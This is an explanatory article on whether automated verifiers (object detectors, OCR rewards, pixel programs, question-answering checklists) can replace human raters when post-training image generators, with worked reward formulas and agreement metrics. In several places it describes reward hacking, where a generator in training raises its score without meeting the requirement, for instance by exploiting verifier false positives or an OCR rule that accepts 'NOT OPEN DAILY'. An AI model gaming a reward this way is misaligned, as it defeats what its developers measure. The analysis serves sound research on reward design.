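# When automated verifiers can replace human raters in aligning generative models

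## What do human raters do in alignment, and what would a verifier take over?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, speech or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of examples until it can produce many kinds of plausible output, but these are often not what the user wanted. An image generator at this stage may draw five giraffes when the prompt asks for four, misspell the words on a shop sign, or produce a picture that is accurate but ugly. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, attribute the problem to the training goal of removing noise from pictures, which does not directly capture composition, texture or faithfulness to the prompt.

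Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which moves the outputs closer to what people want. This is what alignment means for such models, and it requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Traditionally, human raters judge the outputs, either by answering set questions about one output or by choosing between two. A verifier is an automatic check of whether, or how far, an output meets a stated requirement. It may be an object detector that counts the giraffes, a text reader that checks the sign, or a larger model that answers questions about the picture. Raters do several different tasks, and whether verifiers can replace them depends on the task.

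### The training loop

Several later systems build on *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for training image generators. The training program picks a prompt, and the generator produces a group of images for it. Each image is a rollout, an output produced during training only to be scored. A scoring function gives every rollout a number, the reward. An update then adjusts the generator's internal weights to make images like the higher-scoring ones more likely and images like the lower-scoring ones less likely, and the program moves on to new prompts. The images within each group must differ for this to work, so *Flow-GRPO* adds randomness at every step of the drawing process, which in this class of generator is otherwise fixed once the starting noise is chosen.

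"Higher-scoring" here means higher than the other images for the same prompt. The update uses a quantity called the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the generator draws four images, with four, three, five and two giraffes. Liu and colleagues score a count as 1 minus the relative error, so the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.18. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct image an advantage of +1.41, the image with two giraffes −1.41, and the other two zero. The update pushes the generator towards the first image and away from the last, and the middle two have no effect.

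Adding the same amount to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so a scorer that is uniformly too generous does no damage, but one that puts two images in the wrong order pushes the model the wrong way. If all four images receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Xu and colleagues drop such prompts before training starts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the four rewards can also magnify noise. If three images score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, the last has an advantage of 1.73, more than the correct giraffe picture had, although the gap may be only noise in the scorer. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts, which should keep small gaps small. Liu and colleagues also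 add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the tuned model's output distribution close to the original model's.

The training loop requires many scores. Ban and colleagues generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts at every step, which makes 1,152 images to score before the model can be updated. Over 150 steps, the latest point at which they evaluated a model, the total would be 172,800. Nobody can label these images in advance, because the model that generates them changes during training. People can hardly score every image while training runs, so the loop has to use their judgment in some stored form.

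### Three jobs for people

People decide what counts as right, supply the training signal, and test the finished model. A verifier may take over one of these jobs and leave the others to people.

Developers usually define what counts as right in a written guide for raters. The guide for the pairwise image comparisons that Xu and colleagues collected set a strict order of priority, with consistency with the prompt first, then freedom from structural distortion, then texture, then aesthetic appeal. *ImageReward* (2023), an early model of human preferences about images, had annotators label the prompt, then judge each image, then rank the images. The guide for *Z-Reward* (2026) covers four dimensions (alignment with the text, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility), with five score levels each and 15 example images per level. The images alone would take up about 307,200 tokens, the units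 in which a model reads its input, which is too many to give to the reward model that is supposed to imitate the raters. Much of the standard is therefore in examples rather than in rules that someone could copy into a program.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles for annotators of language models, which differ in whose standard applies. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about something independent of the designers, such as whether a medical dose is correct or whether a community finds a phrase offensive. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. Coyne's example of the first role is OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with the researchers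 as a soft threshold for choosing annotators. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

Under this classification, a hand-written verifier is a case of extension, because its designers choose the rule and the software applies it to new cases. This is fairly harmless for counting giraffes. It is more troubling for judging offensiveness, because a few engineers would be deciding a question that isn't theirs alone. Coyne thinks designers should consult the community's standards on offensiveness.

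Verifiers could most directly replace human raters in supplying the training signal. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images generated from the same prompt. In *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators scored six images per prompt from 1 to 5, and the developers discarded images that scored 3 and paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones. Both teams used the pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator directly on the pairs and so needs no separate reward for each new image.

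In the last stage, human raters test the model. Visitors to public "arena" websites see two images for the same prompt, with the models' names hidden, and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's Elo rating, a system also used to rank chess players. Xu and colleagues report that post-training raised their model's rating on one such site from 1115 to 1193.

The *Z-Image* (2025) report describes all three jobs in one pipeline. Its developers broke each prompt into subjects, attributes, actions, spatial constraints and style. Raters clicked on the elements that an image failed to satisfy, and the developers trained a reward model to predict the share satisfied. Automation took over most of the labelling only for rendered text and object counts, where a vision-language model (a model that takes in both images and text) proposed which image was good and which was bad, and people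 checked and cleaned the result. The finished model then went to public arenas for human votes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, trained a generator with a reward that came entirely from programs, but still asked human annotators to compare the result with the original model.

### From choices to a preference model

The usual way to store human judgment for the loop is a preference model: a model trained on many human choices between two outputs to predict which one people would choose. It gives each output a score, and a formula known as Bradley–Terry turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

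P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two images have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring image to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score has no absolute meaning, and the best of several bad images may still beat the others by a wide margin. Once trained, the model can score any new image without a human rater.

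Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on about five million votes from an arena, covering more than 100 image generators. They also tested how the number of votes affects results. A generator tuned with checklist rewards and a preference model trained on 10,000 pairs beat its untuned version in 53.7% of comparisons. This rose to 60.7% with 100,000 pairs, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set. Another AI model judged these comparisons, so the figures are a proxy for human opinion, but they suggest that most of the gain comes fairly early and that the rest requires many more votes.

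Collecting more votes does not fix the main weakness, which is that each vote combines all of an image's qualities into one judgment. Someone who picks the prettier picture may never notice that a requested object is missing. Ban and colleagues found preference scores "largely blind" to such details and added a second reward based on a model's answers to a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each image. Xu and colleagues instead changed the form of the human judgment. They compared a model trained on pairs with one trained on scores from 1 to 5 and preferred the one trained on scores, arguing that a choice records which image is better but not how good it is. Their evidence is a set of sample images rather than a tally of votes.

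### How much of the reward is learned?

Sources of reward differ in how much they rely on a model's learned judgment rather than on rules a person can read. The table orders them from least to most learned judgment, with the human rater last.

| Source of reward | Where learned judgment enters |
|---|---|
| Pixel program or exact match | Nowhere; people write every rule |
| Detector or text reader with rules | In recognising objects or letters; fixed rules do the rest |
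| Question-answering model | In recognising the content and in interpreting each question |
| Holistic model judge | In the overall verdict, under written instructions |
| Preference model | In the overall verdict and in the standard itself, both fitted to past choices |
| Person | Everywhere, including requirements that nobody wrote down |

Researchers disagree about which of these rewards to call "verifiable". Li and colleagues apply the term only to the first row. Their verifiers are short programs that work on the pixels of the image, with no learned detector, text reader or vision-language model, and they count object detectors among the unreliable learned evaluators they want to replace. Liu and colleagues also include the second row. They call a detector that checks objects and software that reads rendered text verifiable, but call PickScore, a preference model, "model-based". *BLIP3o-NEXT*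 (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sorts rewards the same way. *SpatialReward* (2026) applies the term to a reward that combines expert detectors with step-by-step reasoning by a model, and Ban and colleagues extend it to question-answering checks. Work on text and image problems also uses the term inconsistently. *StructVRM* (2025) sorts problems into verifiable, hard to verify and non-verifiable, but sends even the non-verifiable ones to a "model-based verifier".

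The word "verifiable" causes some confusion because it can describe either a requirement or a checker. A requirement is verifiable if it has a definite answer no matter who checks it, such as whether a picture contains four giraffes. A checker is verifiable if it is a program with no learned part, because anyone can inspect the rules it follows. *Z-Image* uses the word in the first sense when it calls counting a verifiable dimension and gives the counting to a vision-language model. A learned checker like this can misread even a clear requirement.

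*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, gives the case for staying near the top of the table. A program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, and developers can work out what it is pushing the model towards, whereas a learned reward is an approximation whose flaws the model can exploit during training. Repeatability is the weakest of these reasons, because a trained detector with frozen weights can also return the same wrong answer every time. Programs are also narrower than human raters. The main benchmark that Li and colleagues built uses eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds, while a person can judge a portrait.

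### Four yardsticks

Comparing a verifier with a human rater requires four measures. Agreement is the share of outputs on which the two give the same verdict. Coverage is the share of what the user or developer wants that the verifier checks. A verifier that only counts giraffes, even perfectly, has low coverage for a prompt that also asks for watercolour and a melancholy mood. Cost includes the computing and labour for each score and the work of building the verifier. Exploitability is how easily a model in training can reward hack, meaning raise its reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure.

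Agreement needs the most care, because the plain percentage can flatter a poor verifier. Take 100 images, of which people call 80 right and 20 wrong (the numbers are invented):

| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 72 | 8 |
| Verifier rejects | 8 | 12 |

In the table, the verifier accepts eight wrong images (false positives) and rejects eight right ones (false negatives). That is 40% of the wrong images but 10% of the right ones. The false positive rate is more worrying for training, because the generator can learn to repeat any error that the verifier accepts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports both kinds of error in mathematics. A strict program rejected the correct answer f(x) = 2x because it was inside a formatting box, and a lenient model judge gave credit for sets that were only partly correct.

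The verifier here agrees with people on 84% of images, but a verifier that accepted everything would agree on 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. People and the verifier each label 80% of images "right", so by chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the verifier that accepts everything gets 0.

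Many verifiers return a graded score and let the developer choose the cut-off. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the probability that the verifier scores a random right output above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. If the only scores are accept and reject, as in the table, AUROC is the average of the share of right images accepted (90%) and the share of wrong images rejected (60%), or 0.75. AUROC suits the training loop fairly well because the loop also depends on how outputs are ranked. However, AUROC pools images from different prompts, while the loop only compares images generated for the same prompt.

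All these measures compare the verifier with human verdicts, which are sometimes the wrong standard. Coyne points out that kappa makes sense when raters are aiming at a single answer, whether a fact or the designers' view. When raters represent a population with different tastes, their disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to learn, and a verifier that always matched the majority would misrepresent everyone else. High agreement on a fixed sample also doesn't establish that a verifier is safe to train against, because the sample comes from a generator that has not yet adapted to the verifier. Training selects for whatever the verifier accepts, including its false positives.

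## How do detectors, text readers and pixel programs score an image?

A rule-based verifier measures something in an image and then applies a fixed rule to the measurement. For a prompt such as "four giraffes", an object detector marks every giraffe it finds, and a line of code checks whether the total is four. The detector may miss a giraffe, or the rule may differ from what people mean by the prompt. A better detector can correct only the first kind of error.

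### Detecting objects

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) introduced one of the most widely used verifiers of this kind in *GENEVAL*. They designed GenEval as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing image generators, and *Flow-GRPO*, by Liu and colleagues, later used it as a training reward. Its 553 short prompts cover six categories: a single object, two objects, a count, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. The prompts are built from templates such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]", with object names from COCO, a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. The counts run only from two to four.

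Each GenEval prompt comes with a record in a fixed format. For "a photo of a red bicycle", the record lists one object of the class bicycle, with a count of 1 and the colour red. The verifier uses this record instead of interpreting the English sentence, which removes one source of error. However, GenEval cannot score a user's own free-form prompt, because it has no record.

GenEval detects objects with Mask2Former, a model trained on the COCO photographs. For each object, it returns a category, a rectangular box around the object, a mask (the exact pixels that belong to it) and a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally keeps every object with a confidence above 0.3. But when an image contained several objects of the same kind, the detector tended to return too many boxes, most of them with low confidence. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised the cut-off to 0.9 for counting, which increased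 agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, from 0.37 to 0.65.

To measure an object's colour, GenEval crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's mask grey. It then uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of ten colours. The best match becomes the measured colour. Grey is not one of the ten, partly because grey objects are easy to confuse with black or white ones. When Ghosh and colleagues gave CLIP the whole image for prompts with two differently coloured objects, its results agreed with people's judgements hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.01). Cropping the image and painting the background grey raised kappa to 0.49.

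Position is arithmetic on the boxes. If objects A and B have their centres at x_A and x_B, and their boxes have widths w_A and w_B, then B is to the right of A when

x_B > x_A + 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

The rules for left, above and below have the same form, but the vertical ones use heights instead of widths. The last term requires a visible offset. If both objects are 200 pixels wide, their centres must be more than 40 pixels apart. Ghosh and colleagues added this term because people do not describe two merged objects as left or right of each other, and chose the factor 0.1 because it gave the best match with human annotators.

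GenEval passes an image only if everything in the record is right, and it reports which check failed when an image doesn't pass. Extra objects count against an image only in the counting category, so a picture with three books and two laptops passes for "a photo of a book and a laptop", although many people would call it wrong.

Some of GenEval's errors are measurement errors. The detector's mask may include the holes in an object, so the wall behind a red bicycle counts as part of the bicycle and distorts the colour estimate. Overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into a single box. The detector was trained mostly on photographs and makes mistakes on clip art. Its categories are also coarse, so GenEval can count people but not their fingers. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the detector missed a dining table in a recent generator's image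 and labelled it a bench with a confidence of 0.86. COCO mostly shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. Because the confidence was so high, no reasonable cut-off would have filtered out the mistake.

The position rule can be wrong even when the detector finds both objects perfectly. Kamath and colleagues point out that it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two boxes overlap so much. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels tall, from tabletop to floor, and a suitcase 300 pixels tall stands on the floor beneath it. The boxes share a bottom edge, so the suitcase's centre is only 50 pixels below the table's. The rule requires more than 0.1 × (400 + 300) = 70 pixels, so the image fails. People say "under" when something is in the space below the tabletop, and comparing the boxes' centres doesn't test for that.

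### From pass or fail to partial credit

A pass-or-fail verdict is enough for a benchmark but gives a training program little to work with. If the generator draws three, two, one and no giraffes when the prompt asks for four, all four images fail and the update learns nothing. The relative-error score that Liu and colleagues use for counts gives each of them a different reward:

reward = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

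N_gen is the number of objects in the image and N_ref is the number in the prompt. For colour and position, Liu and colleagues give part of the reward if the number of objects is correct and the rest if the colour or position is also correct.

Other developers grade the same mistakes differently. *SpatialReward* uses e^−|error|, which depends on how many objects the count is off by and not on how many the prompt asked for:

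| Asked for | Drawn | Ghosh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *SpatialReward* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | pass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 or 5 | fail | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | fail | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 9 | fail | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The choice of formula has some effect, but less than the table suggests, because the training loop compares only images for the same prompt, and the two graded formulas always put those in the same order. In the earlier group of images with four, three, five and two giraffes, the two near misses had no effect on the update. Under the exponential formula, the correct image gets +1.65, the near misses −0.31 each and the image with two giraffes −1.03, so the update also pushes the generator away from near misses.

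### Reading text

For a prompt that asks for words in the image, such as a shop sign that reads "OPEN DAILY", the measurement comes from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads the text in a picture. The rule compares the reading with the requested words. Liu and colleagues use

reward = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the number of characters in the requested text. N_e is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If the sign reads "OPEN DALY", inserting the missing "I" corrects it, so the edit distance is 1. The requested text has ten characters, counting the space, so the reward is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

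The formula leaves open what happens when the image contains other words as well, and here the details of the code matter. Bytedance's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* (2026), part of a library for training image and video generators, removes all spaces, ignores capital letters and then checks whether the requested text appears anywhere in the reading. If it does, the distance is zero, however much other text surrounds it. Only if it does not appear does the code compute an edit distance, over everything the reader found. Code that descends from *Flow-GRPO* follows the same rule. Applied to the shop sign, it gives these scores:

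| Text in the image | Reward |
|---|---|
| OPEN DAILY | 1.00 |
| OPEN DALY | 0.89 |
| CAFE OPEN DAILY | 1.00 |
| CAFE OPEN DALY | 0.44 |
| NOT OPEN DAILY | 1.00 |

The misspelled sign gets 0.89 rather than 0.9 because the code removes the space, leaving nine characters. Extra words don't lower the reward if the requested text is perfect. But once a single letter is wrong, every extra letter adds to the distance, and the word "CAFE" takes away almost half the reward. Ignoring extra text can be reasonable, since a street scene may well contain other signs. But the rule treats a plausible café name and a patch of gibberish alike, and it accepts a sign that means the opposite of what the user wanted.

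Bytedance's code limits the distance to the length of the requested text, and the reward is zero when the distance reaches that limit. A comment in the code incorrectly describes a penalty of only one character when the text reader returns many extra ones. Anyone who relied on the comment would misjudge what the reward encourages, which is a reason to test even a short rule on examples like the ones above.

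Even with a simple scoring rule, the same image can earn different rewards on different runs, because the code's text reader is a vision-language model that by default picks its words with some randomness. Such a model might also read "DALY" as "DAILY", because it has learned which words are likely. A conventional text reader is less prone to both problems.

### Checking pixels directly

The pixel programs in Verifiable Visual Rewards, a method from Li and colleagues (September 2026), need no learned models because the prompts ask only for coloured circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds. The requirements can still be elaborate. The library has 46 types of requirement, including "twice as many A as B", "between", "closer than" and "each A is inside a different B".

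Combining such requirements at random would produce impossible prompts. No image can satisfy "A contains B, B contains C, and C contains A", although any two of the three can hold together. Li and colleagues avoid this by starting from a scene. Their generator places shapes on a canvas, lists the library requirements that the scene meets, and uses templates to turn a selection of them into an English prompt. The original scene satisfies the whole prompt, so a correct image always exists.

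One scene has three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles. Besides the colour, shape and count of each group, the generator finds 15 other facts about the scene, such as that there are more circles than squares and that the triangles are all in one row. A prompt made from this scene asks for three cyan circles, two pink triangles and "the same number of yellow squares and pink triangles". The generator leaves out the number of squares because the comparison already determines it. A formula estimates each prompt's difficulty from the number of objects and requirements, so developers can generate as many easy or hard prompts as they want.

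Before keeping a prompt, the prompt generator draws a matching scene and confirms that the verifier accepts it. It then changes one requirement so that the scene no longer fits, and confirms that the verifier rejects it. All 10,720 prompts in the two published benchmarks passed both checks, which shows that each prompt can be satisfied. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image refused one of them as contradictory because the prompt required nine red squares in one column and also "not all in the same row", but nine squares stacked in a column meet both requirements. Because the checks use clean drawings, they don't show how well the verifier handles the smudged and distorted shapes that image generators produce.

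To score an image, the program takes the median colour along the border as the background. It sorts strongly coloured pixels outside the background into eight hue ranges and makes a mask for each. After removing stray pixels and filling small holes, it joins neighbouring pixels of the same colour into connected components, which it treats as candidate objects.

The program then identifies each component's shape by how much of its bounding box it fills. An upright square fills the whole box, a circle fills about 79% (π/4) and a triangle fills half. A square balanced on one corner also fills half. To tell it from a triangle, the program checks whether the component's centre of mass is at the centre of its box, which is true only of the square. If two circles touch and merge into one component, the program compares its area with that of a single circle and counts it as two.

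One Python function then checks each requirement. For "A is to the left of B", the function left_of takes the average horizontal position of the objects in each group and subtracts A's from B's. The result is a distance δ, which the function compares with a margin m:

pass if δ ≥ m; partial credit = δ / m, limited to between 0 and 1

Suppose the margin is 24 pixels, the published code's default for "below". A red circle 30 pixels to the left of a blue square passes with full credit. At 12 pixels it fails but gets a credit of 0.5, and it gets nothing if it is no farther left than the square. Partial credit lets the training program reward progress in the right direction before the circle is far enough left to pass. Because of the averaging, three circles can count as "left of" a square even if one is on its right, as long as the other two are far enough to the left. The library has a separate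 type, all_left_of, for prompts that require every circle to be on the left.

Li and colleagues combine the results in two ways. The benchmark score is the product of all the pass-or-fail results, so one failure makes it zero. The training reward starts from a weighted sum of partial credits, in which the requested objects have the largest weight (0.55) and the background the smallest (0.05). The program multiplies this sum by penalty factors for wrong counts, failed relations, and extra or forbidden objects.

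Without the penalties, a generator could score well without learning to count. Suppose the prompt asks for four red circles on a white background, and the image has three but is otherwise perfect. The credit for the count is 0.75, but the count is only one part of the sum, so the total is still 0.93. Multiplying by the penalty factor for the count, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775, lowers the reward to 0.72. An image with five circles gets at most 0.54, because the program treats the fifth circle as both a wrong count and an unrequested object. The formula in *Flow-GRPO* gives 0.75 for either image.

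The program scores images without a learned model, but it relies on human judgment. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set its boundaries, such as the range of hues each colour name covers, how close two objects must be to count as touching, and how much bigger one must be to count as larger. They found no stable boundary for absolute size, so their prompts never ask for a "large" circle, only for one that is larger than something else. GenEval's confidence cut-off for counting and its offset for positions were also fitted to human judgments. In both systems, people answered a few narrow questions in advance, and the program applies their answers to every later image.

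Pixel programs work only when the picture is as simple as their rules assume. In one image from an open-weight generator, a circle that should have been purple shaded from purple into pink. The purple mask covered only the upper part of the circle, and of the three shapes, that part looked most like a triangle. A person would probably have seen a circle with uneven colour. The method tolerates some irregularity, and it accepted a textured crayon drawing in uneven light because the stray patches of colour were too small to count as objects. But adding another function would not extend it to giraffes, since no fixed range of hue and outline identifies a giraffe.

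### Combining detectors for richer layouts

*SpatialReward* instead adds learned models to handle prompts that people might actually write. Its first component, the Prompt Decomposer, is a vision-language model that replaces GenEval's ready-made records. It turns a free-form prompt into a list of objects, counts, attributes, relations and pieces of text, and a second list of things the image must not contain. To train it, the developers built about 100,000 structured records and had GPT-4o write prompts to match. Because the records came first, as with the scene generator, the developers already had the correct record for every prompt.

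Several specialised models then measure the image. The object detectors accept any object name, not just COCO's 80 categories. CLIP classifies colours much as it does in GenEval. Other models estimate which way each object faces and how far it is from the viewer, which two-dimensional boxes cannot show. The verifier can therefore check that a dog is facing left or that a chair is behind a table.

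For text, the verifier checks the place as well as the words:

text reward = similarity of the words × share of the text's area inside the object's box

If the image shows "OPEN DAILY" spelled correctly but only 60% of the lettering is inside the box around the shop sign, the reward is 0.6. The same words in the sky would get 0, whereas the plain OCR reward would give them a full score. The program multiplies the OCR score by the fraction inside the box for every piece of text in the image and keeps the highest result, so gibberish elsewhere still doesn't lower the reward. The box also only roughly approximates the sign's surface, so words hanging in front of the sign would score the same as words painted on it.

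*SpatialReward* uses another vision-language model, instead of fixed rules, to score the relations between objects. It argues that simple geometry struggles to distinguish "on" from "above" and fails when the right answer depends on context, as with the suitcase under the table. The model receives the detected boxes and the earlier scores, reasons step by step about whether the relation holds, and returns a score. The final reward adds up these scores for everything the prompt requires and subtracts the scores for anything it excludes.

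The detectors' measurements therefore affect the final reward only as evidence for a learned judge. That judge could accept the suitcase that GenEval's arithmetic rejects, but it could also misread boxes that the detectors got right. Also, if the Prompt Decomposer leaves a requirement out of its list, no later step checks it.

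## How do question-answering models score an image?

A question-answering verifier replaces fixed rules with questions in ordinary language. GenEval's box arithmetic would probably reject the picture of the suitcase under the table. A question-answering verifier instead gives the picture to a vision-language model with the question "Is the suitcase under the table?" and turns the answer into a score. Nobody has to define "under", and the same model can answer questions about materials, actions or the weather. The score depends on which questions the verifier uses and how accurately the model answers them.

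### Splitting the prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) established the approach that later methods revised. It uses a language model, GPT-3, to list the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the questions about the element "three" are "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer "yes", and "how many dogs are there?", with choices from 1 to 4.

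A second language model, UnifiedQA, answers each question from the prompt alone, and the program drops the question if the answer doesn't match GPT-3's. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with the answer "beach" and once with "ocean". The same prompt and question can't produce both answers, so at least one of the two question-answer pairs fails this check.

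A visual question-answering (VQA) model then answers the remaining questions from the generated image:

TIFA score = answers that match the expected ones / number of questions

If five of six answers match, the score is 0.83, and the sixth question shows what went wrong.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found several weaknesses in such lists of questions. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" combines two requirements, so the answer "no" could mean a red motorcycle or no motorcycle. Asking both "is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" counts the same requirement twice. VQA models also gave contradictory answers, such as that the image had no motorcycle and that the motorcycle was blue, so the image earned credit for the colour of an object the model had said was absent.

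In this method, a language model first splits the prompt into atoms, the smallest parts that an image can satisfy or fail. It then turns each atom into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on which. If the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no, the verifier skips the question about its colour.

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, use the same structure and illustrate it with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Suppose the image shows a blue chair with a red cushion and no cat, and the VQA model takes the cushion's colour for the cat's:

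| Question | Depends on | Answer if asked | Score with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | – | no | 0 |
| Is the cat red? | cat | yes | 0 |
| Is there a chair? | – | yes | 1 |
| Is the chair blue? | chair | yes | 1 |
| Is the cat sitting on the chair? | cat, chair | no | 0 |

This image scores 3/5, or 0.6, on a flat list of questions. With dependencies it scores 0.4, because the cat is missing and the image therefore also loses the point for the cat's colour.

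### One question about the whole prompt

Some prompts lose their meaning when a program splits them into separate questions. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". Davidsonian Scene Graph turned it into questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". An image with an angry caller and a happy sitter could pass both, because neither question connects the mood to the activity.

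Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no.")

A vision-language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes" as the image's score. Two images that would both get the answer "yes" can therefore receive different scores, say 0.97 and 0.61, which a training program can compare. The method doesn't need a language model to write questions, but a low score doesn't show which requirement failed, and the model must check every detail of a long prompt at once.

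### Averaging over atoms

Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with GenEval 2 in December 2025, combines separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. It has one question for each atom and averages the probabilities that the model gives to the expected answers:

Soft-TIFA score = mean of P(expected answer to question i), over all N atoms

Take the prompt "three pink pigs", which has three atoms: the pigs, their colour and their number. Suppose the image shows four pink pigs, and the model gives the expected answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. There are two ways to average them:

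arithmetic mean = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.68

geometric mean = (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.20)^(1/3) = 0.56

The arithmetic mean estimates how much of the prompt the image satisfies. The geometric mean is for judging whether the image satisfies the whole prompt, because one very low probability pulls it down sharply. The image of four pigs has one clear mistake and a geometric mean of 0.56. An image with three doubtful details, with a probability of 0.68 on each of the three atoms, would have the same arithmetic mean but a higher geometric mean of 0.68.

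The geometric mean overestimates the probability that the whole image is right. If the three judgments were independent, that probability would be their product, 0.17, but the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, 0.56. On GenEval 2, the geometric mean for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6%, while people found only 31.0% of its images entirely correct. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are correct, and it was much closer, at 82.8% against the 84.4% that people marked correct. The overestimate matters less in training, because all the images for one prompt have the same number of atoms, so taking the root doesn't change their order.

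Kamath and colleagues write both the prompts and the questions from templates, so every atom in a prompt gets a question. A user's free-form prompt has no template, so a language model must write the questions.

### When the right answer is "no"

TIFA stored an expected answer for every question, but many later methods count only "yes" as correct. This fails for a prompt such as "a street with no cars" if the question is "Are there cars?". The answer for a correct image is "no", which is scored as wrong.

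Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, have the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt alone. The score is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes | image) × P(yes | prompt) + P(no | image) × P(no | prompt)

Suppose that, for an empty street, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 from the image and 0.02 from the prompt, with the remaining probability on "no". A rule that always treats "yes" as correct gives the image a score of 0.05. Scoring the image by the agreement between the two sets of probabilities gives 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93.

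DEPICT also uses the answers from the prompt to weight each question. The weight is the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so a question that the prompt leaves open, with both at 0.5, has no effect. DEPICT then averages the weighted result with a VQAScore-style answer about the whole prompt, to recover links between details that separate questions miss.

Ramos and colleagues raised accuracy on a test of negated descriptions from 19% to 88% by scoring agreement instead of the fixed "yes". They kept the same vision-language model and questions, so the scoring rule had caused most of the failures. VQAScore reached 85% with the same model because its single question keeps the word "no".

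### Checklists as training rewards

The methods described so far were first used to test finished generators. In 2025 and 2026, developers turned them into training rewards, usually called checklists or rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge applies one by one.

*Arena-T2I Hard* divides the work between two models. A large one, Gemini-3-Pro, writes the questions once for each prompt before training starts. Its instructions require it to cover every important detail, test one attribute per question and add nothing that the prompt doesn't mention or imply. During training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, answers the questions for each new image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers, and a "no" to one question counts as a "no" to every question that depends on it. This division saves a lot of computing, because the training prompts have about 18 questions each and a step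 with 1,152 images can require about 21,000 answers.

Every question counts equally, so if a prompt has one question about its main subject and ten about the background, the score could depend mostly on the background. The dependency rule partly corrects this, because when the subject is missing, the questions about its clothes, pose and position also fail. When *Arena-T2I Hard* removed the rule, the generator trained without it won 45.8% of AI-judged comparisons with the one trained under the full method.

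RubricRL, a 2025 method, uses a flat list that mixes questions about the prompt with questions about image quality, such as whether the cat's anatomy is right. In the version that *Arena-T2I Hard* rebuilt for comparison, Gemini-3-Pro wrote an average of 15.5 questions per prompt, all with equal weight. People write only the instructions for the model that writes these criteria.

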